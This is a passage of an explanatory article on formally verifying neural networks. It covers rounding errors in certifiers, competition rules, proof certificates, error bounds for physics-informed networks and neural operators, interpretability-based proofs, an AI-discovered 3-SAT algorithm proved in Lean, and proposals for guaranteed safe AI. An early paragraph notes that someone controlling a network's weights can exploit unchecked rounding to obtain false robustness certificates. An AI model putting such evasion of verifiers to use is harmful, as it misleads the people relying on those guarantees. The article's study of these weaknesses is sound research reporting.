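How much this matters in practice seems to depend on where the network came from. Murray examined three ordinary image classifiers and a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic but assumes that the network does too. Murray found false certificates, but only for changes to an image of about two millionths or less. At the radii people normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search found no certified test image that rounding made vulnerable. The rounding errors were tiny, and most images had passed by a wide margin. But the certifier never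 checks the size of the rounding errors, and Murray showed that someone who controls the weights can make them large enough to produce false certificates for ordinary images.

The compressed sensing networks are more like the ordinary classifiers, since they are small and nobody designed them to deceive a verifier. But their proofs may have smaller margins, because branch and bound finishes with a piece as soon as its bound is on the right side of zero, however close. With many pieces, some bounds will probably be close enough to zero for rounding to change their sign. The network could still be correct in that case, because the true logit is usually further from zero than the bound.

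One remedy is to require every bound to clear zero by more than the largest possible rounding error, though this requires some extra splitting. Murray applies the same idea to image classifiers, increasing the required margin by an upper limit on how far rounding can move the outputs. With 32-bit numbers, the larger margin reduced the share of images that were both certified and correctly classified from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST, and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. With 64-bit numbers, neither share fell, so running a small decoder at the higher precision may be the easiest fix.

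A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network, using tools built for ordinary software. These tools model the floating-point operations themselves. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 912 examples with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of the examples, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

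### Checking the verifier

A verifier can also be wrong because of a bug. If it reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input, although rounding complicates this check. The annual competition for neural network verifiers used to accept counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints of a specification, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct.

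Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers changed the rule in 2026. The input must now satisfy the original specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions. If the output misses the specification's constraints by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but its answer can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle every borderline case, because the reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic.

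When a verifier reports that a property holds, there is no single input that would confirm this. Some verifiers therefore produce a certificate that a separate, simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes certificates as trees that reproduce the verifier's search. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025), the tree grows with the number of splits and can take up a lot of memory, and the verifier has to turn off any optimisation that the certificate format doesn't support.

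The compressed sensing verifier, as Bunel and colleagues describe it, returns "true" and nothing else when it succeeds. It could produce a certificate by saving the final list of pieces. A checker would then confirm that the pieces cover the whole signal class and recompute the bound on each one. The checker would not need to search, although the list might contain millions of pieces.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) goes further by defining the network itself in Lean, a proof assistant with a small trusted core that checks every proof. It uses the same definition to run the network, compute bounds and check certificates from other tools, so there are fewer conversions between programs that could introduce errors. A network built elsewhere still has to be exported to Lean, and Lean doesn't verify the exporter. The framework also includes an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic,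 but code that runs on a GPU remains outside the proof, and users have to assume or test that it matches the definition.

Checked methods currently confirm fewer cases than unchecked tools. On 30 digit-classification problems, an unchecked tool reported 13 as safe, while the best checked method in Lean confirmed six. Even those six checks used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, whose behaviour is assumed, not proved.

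## Where else has verification been used to show that a network's answers are right?

Bunel, Dvijotham and Kumar, who worked on "Verified Neural Compressed Sensing", also helped build a verifier for neural networks that solve differential equations. These tasks are exactly defined too, but the networks return real numbers that are almost never exactly right, so the verifier has to bound the error over the whole domain instead of checking a sign.

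### Bounding the error in a differential equation

A physics-informed neural network takes a time t and a position x and returns u(t, x), an estimate of some quantity at that point, such as the concentration of a pollutant in groundwater. Putting the estimate into the equation shows how well it fits. Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, requires this expression to be zero everywhere:

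f = ∂u/∂t + u · ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) · ∂²u/∂x²

A network's estimate leaves a non-zero remainder, called the residual. Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, count a network as correct if it meets three conditions, each with a tolerance that the user chooses:

1. At the starting time, the squared difference between the network's output and the given initial values stays within the first tolerance at every position.
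2. At the edges of the domain, the squared error in the boundary conditions stays within the second tolerance at all times.
3. The squared residual stays within the third tolerance at every time and position.

Their verifier, ∂-CROWN, extends bound propagation to the derivatives in the equation. The chain rule turns each derivative of a network into another layer-by-layer computation with the same weights, so the verifier can bound it above and below by linear functions too. It then divides the domain into boxes and repeatedly splits the one with the largest gap between the certified bound and the values found by sampling.

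One of the networks Eiras and colleagues examined solves the diffusion-sorption equation, which describes how contaminants spread through groundwater. It takes 0.0027 seconds per point, compared with about a minute for a conventional solver. The largest squared residual they found was 0.0011 when they sampled 10,000 random points, but 21.09 when they sampled a million. The verifier proved an upper limit of 21.34 after 2.4 million seconds (about four weeks) on a laptop.

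The larger sample exposed the problem, and the proof then showed that no point in the domain is much worse than the worst one sampled. The bounds were looser for Burgers' equation, where the largest squared residual in a million samples was 0.018 and the certified limit was 0.103. Most of the computing time went on the residual, since all but one of the checks on the initial and boundary conditions took less than ten minutes.

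All these networks have only two inputs, so the verifier could cover the domain with millions of boxes. The same approach would not work on a 50-entry signal, because halving each entry's range just once would produce about 10¹⁵ boxes.

### Why a small residual isn't enough

A network can meet all three conditions and still be far from the true solution. For example, the equation du/dt = 10u with u = 0 at t = 0 has the exact solution u = 0 at all times. The function 0.0001 · (e^{10t} − 1) also starts at zero and has a residual of only 0.001 everywhere, but it reaches about 2.2 by t = 1 because the equation amplifies small errors over time.

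A solution can also have a large residual when its values are nearly right. Adding 0.0001 · sin(1000x) to an exact solution changes it by at most 0.0001 but changes its second derivative by up to 100. The diffusion-sorption network's large residual therefore proves that the network violates the equation badly somewhere, but it doesn't measure the error in the predicted concentrations.

Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no formal guarantee about the solution error. For Burgers' equation, they compared the network's solutions at several stages of training with those of a numerical solver, and found that the residual error and the solution error tended to fall together. Proving a bound on the solution error requires a stability estimate, a theorem that limits how much a particular equation can amplify an error.

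Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, use such theorems. Their simplest case is the Poisson equation, −u″ = a, on an interval of length L with given values at both ends. If the residual is at most r in size and the error at the ends is at most b, then everywhere on the interval

|network's answer − true solution| ≤ (L²/8) · r + b

The factor L²/8 comes from the peak of a parabola. The error's second derivative is at most r in absolute value. Among functions that are zero at both ends and obey that limit, r · x(L − x)/2 rises highest, with a peak of rL²/8.

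For one trained network with L = 1, the certified limits were 0.1105 on the residual and 0.0162 on the solution error. The actual error was about 0.0031, so the guarantee is useful. For the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves, the certified limit on the solution error was 18.03, while the actual error was about 0.0007. The verifier bounded the residual tightly there too, but the limit on the error was loose because the equation was close to resonance, where small disturbances can grow enormously, and the stability estimate has to allow for the worst case. For chaotic systems, stability estimates grow exponentially with time and soon become useless.

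### Between the grid points

Hsiang and colleagues study neural operators, which are networks that take a function as input and return another function. For the Poisson equation, the input is the force a and the output is the solution u. One trained operator can therefore solve many versions of an equation, whereas a physics-informed network usually solves one.

A computer normally stores the input function as a list of values at grid points, and an ordinary verifier uses only those values. Suppose the grid has eight points, at 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on. Adding 0.1 · (1 − cos(16πx)) to the input doesn't change its values at those points, because the cosine equals 1 at each of them. But the added function averages 0.1, and Hsiang et al. construct a simple operator whose output rises by 0.1 everywhere as a result. A verifier that works on the grid would treat the original and changed inputs as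 identical.

Their method bounds each function's value at the grid points and its slope between them, which limits how far the function can stray from those values. It also computes the integrals in the neural operator's layers with a guaranteed limit on the numerical error. The resulting bounds hold at every point.

Unlike the compressed sensing proofs, each solution-error certificate covers only one input, so every new force needs its own. A certificate took 29 seconds for the one-dimensional Poisson equation, which a conventional solver could solve much faster. Hsiang and colleagues also bounded outputs over small sets of similar input functions, but those bounds guarantee only robustness.

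Hsiang and colleagues' largest example is a weather model with 572.5 million parameters. Given one state of the atmosphere, it predicted temperatures six hours later, at 5 p.m. on 15 July 2023. They proved that the highest temperature it predicted anywhere in a rectangle around California was at most 47.240°C. The highest prediction on the model's own grid was 47.194°C. The proof took 3.64 hours to compute on one GPU.

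This certificate covers only the model's prediction, so it would be equally valid if the real temperature had been 35°C or 55°C. The model learned from past data, and there is no known closed-form equation for checking its residual. The input is also partly an assumption, because the weather data exist only on a grid and the researchers had to choose a smooth function to fill the gaps.

### Was the compressed sensing network the first?

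Bunel and colleagues claim the first automatic proof that a network is correct. The physics-informed networks don't undermine this claim, because meeting the three conditions doesn't guarantee a correct solution. Work on databases comes closer to undermining it.

A database index takes a key, such as a customer number, and finds the position of the matching record in a sorted list. In a learned index, a network predicts the position and the software searches nearby. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* included a benchmark of these networks. The benchmark's specification limits how far the predicted position may be from the right one for every key, including keys that aren't in the database.

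If the software always searches at least that far, it will find every record. The specification therefore covers the entire task and, combined with the search, guarantees an exact answer, although the network alone can still be several positions off. The problem is also much simpler than compressed sensing, because the network takes one number and returns one number. Running the network on every key in the database gives the largest error for those keys, so only the values in between require a verifier.

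The competition benchmark only defined the problem, but other researchers were building networks to satisfy such specifications. *Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems*, by Tan, Zhu and Guo, introduced a framework called Ouroboros and used learned indexes as its case study. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, by Tan, Liu and colleagues (2023), describes the framework as a loop of training and verification that produces networks with user-defined properties. Bunel and colleagues don't mention learned indexes in their discussion of earlier work.

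The claim in "Verified Neural Compressed Sensing" holds only in a narrower form. The paper's networks seem to be the first whose own outputs an automated verifier proved exactly right on a task with many inputs. But earlier work had already trained a network against a specification that covers a whole task and then verified it automatically.

Most verification of networks that aren't classifiers still uses weaker specifications. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition included networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. The verifier checks whether the predictions break physical constraints, such as the limits on each power line, by more than a set amount when demand varies slightly around a known case. The task is an optimisation problem, so a network's predictions could satisfy every constraint and still be a needlessly expensive way to meet demand. Another benchmark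 requires a proof that a network controlling a small drone keeps it stable within a certain region. Stability may be all a user needs from a controller, but the proof relies on a second network that only approximates how the drone moves.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the weights

All these verifiers treat a network as a list of operations to bound, and they work without an explanation of how the network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead first worked out by hand what algorithm the weights implement, then used that knowledge to write shorter proofs.

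Their networks are small transformers, with one layer and one attention head, trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers trained 151 of them, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, but takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The researchers asked whether a proof could use fewer.

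The networks' attention head gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one, so the largest number dominates. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output.

Because attention computes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could show that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones with at most three different numbers. For (5, 3, 20, 10), these include (5, 5, 20, 10) and (3, 3, 20, 10). Checking only the simpler sequences takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.31%. Even shorter proofs, with about 2²¹ operations, use more of the hand-made explanation, but the best of them guarantees an accuracy of only around 70%.

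The accuracy is lost because the explanation is only approximately true, and each proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out has the worst possible effect. In one case the researchers approximated several weight matrices separately, each with a small error. The worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that often there is no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in practice.

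These proofs differ from the compressed sensing proofs in two ways. First, they bound the average accuracy over all inputs, so they allow mistakes. The networks do make some, and an accuracy of 99.92% means about 13,000 wrong answers. Second, although a computer calculates each bound, the researchers had to design the 102 proof strategies. A strategy works for any network that uses the same method, and Gross and colleagues applied theirs to all 151 networks.

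### Verifying an algorithm instead of a network

In October 2026, AI systems wrote a new algorithm for a famous problem, along with a computer-checkable proof that it is correct. The algorithm is an ordinary one, not a trained network.

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made up of clauses with three terms each. Trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster algorithms existed, but under the exponential time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, every algorithm needs at least 2^{cn} steps for some fixed c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes how OpenAI disproved this hypothesis. OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions, and the main factor in its running time is 2 raised to a multiple of n · log log n / √(log n), which grows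 more slowly than n. A proof in Lean, the proof assistant used by TorchLean, covers a slightly weaker bound.

Anthropic independently found a similar result. According to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model discovered the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, writing 14 million tokens. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. This result also has a Lean proof.

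The specification here is full, because it requires the algorithm to return the right count for every formula, and it also limits the running time. It covers formulas of every size, whereas a verified decoder works for a single sensing matrix and a fixed number of non-zero entries. The proof can cover every size because it uses a general argument about the algorithm instead of dividing the inputs into cases. Lean checks each step, but people still have to confirm that the proved theorem is the one they meant. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the statement in OpenAI's Lean proof and found that it correctly expresses the intended result for the weaker bound.

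Szeider also calculated that the algorithm just tries every possibility for any formula with fewer than 2^{131071} variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula large enough for it to do better, so it has no practical use and won't speed up the verification of neural networks. Fortnow adds that even in theory it gives nothing new for some other hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

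### Could a proof cover general-purpose AI?

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued for much broader guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

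Ruling out disasters is easier than proving every answer right, and for many purposes it matters more. It also doesn't require a full specification. A system that runs a chemical plant could satisfy a rule that the pressure in a tank must never exceed a limit, even if it made many poor decisions.

But someone has to define exactly what counts as a disaster, and the proof is only as reliable as the world model. For two aircraft, a few numbers and the equations of motion provide much of what is needed. Nobody has a comparable model of how a chatbot's advice affects its readers, or a precise definition of the harm the chatbot must avoid.

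Specifications are hard to write even for narrow systems. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) points out that hand-written specifications tend to cover only part of the input space and can be ambiguous or wrong in unusual cases. For example, one rule for video streaming is ambiguous because it requires a network to "eventually" stop choosing the lowest resolution if the video downloads faster than it plays.

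Jin and colleagues instead generate specifications from data. A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes, and the specification for each box is the range of correct outputs found there. These specifications are only probably right. With 50,000 examples, a specification that fits 97% of them gets a certified accuracy of at least 96.45%, with 95% confidence. This overstates the guarantee because the formula counts every example outside a box as a success, so a specification that covers 1% of inputs scores at least 99% even if it is wrong on all of them. The formula also assumes that the specification was chosen before anyone looked at the data, but Jin and colleagues derive theirs from the same examples.

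Size is the other obstacle. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its vision transformers had only two or three layers because their proposers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. The weather model is larger still, but its certificate covers only one input. Hsiang and colleagues didn't attempt a robustness proof for it because the bounds loosen exponentially with depth when the input can vary, and the model has eight layers. Large language models have many more layers, and a useful guarantee would have to cover an enormous variety of prompts.

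Understanding the weights might shorten the proofs, but the errors that ruined some of the guarantees for a one-layer transformer could build up across far more layers in a deeper model. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for heuristic guarantees about typical behaviour instead of the worst case. That might make larger models manageable, but it would give up the certainty that a proof is supposed to provide.

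It may be more practical to verify what a general-purpose system produces than to verify the system itself. Nobody proved anything about the models that found the 3-SAT algorithms, or needed to, because the Lean proofs are valid regardless of how those models work or how large they are. This approach still requires a specification, so it works for a theorem or a sorting program, but not for medical advice or a business plan, where nobody can write down the statement that Lean should check.
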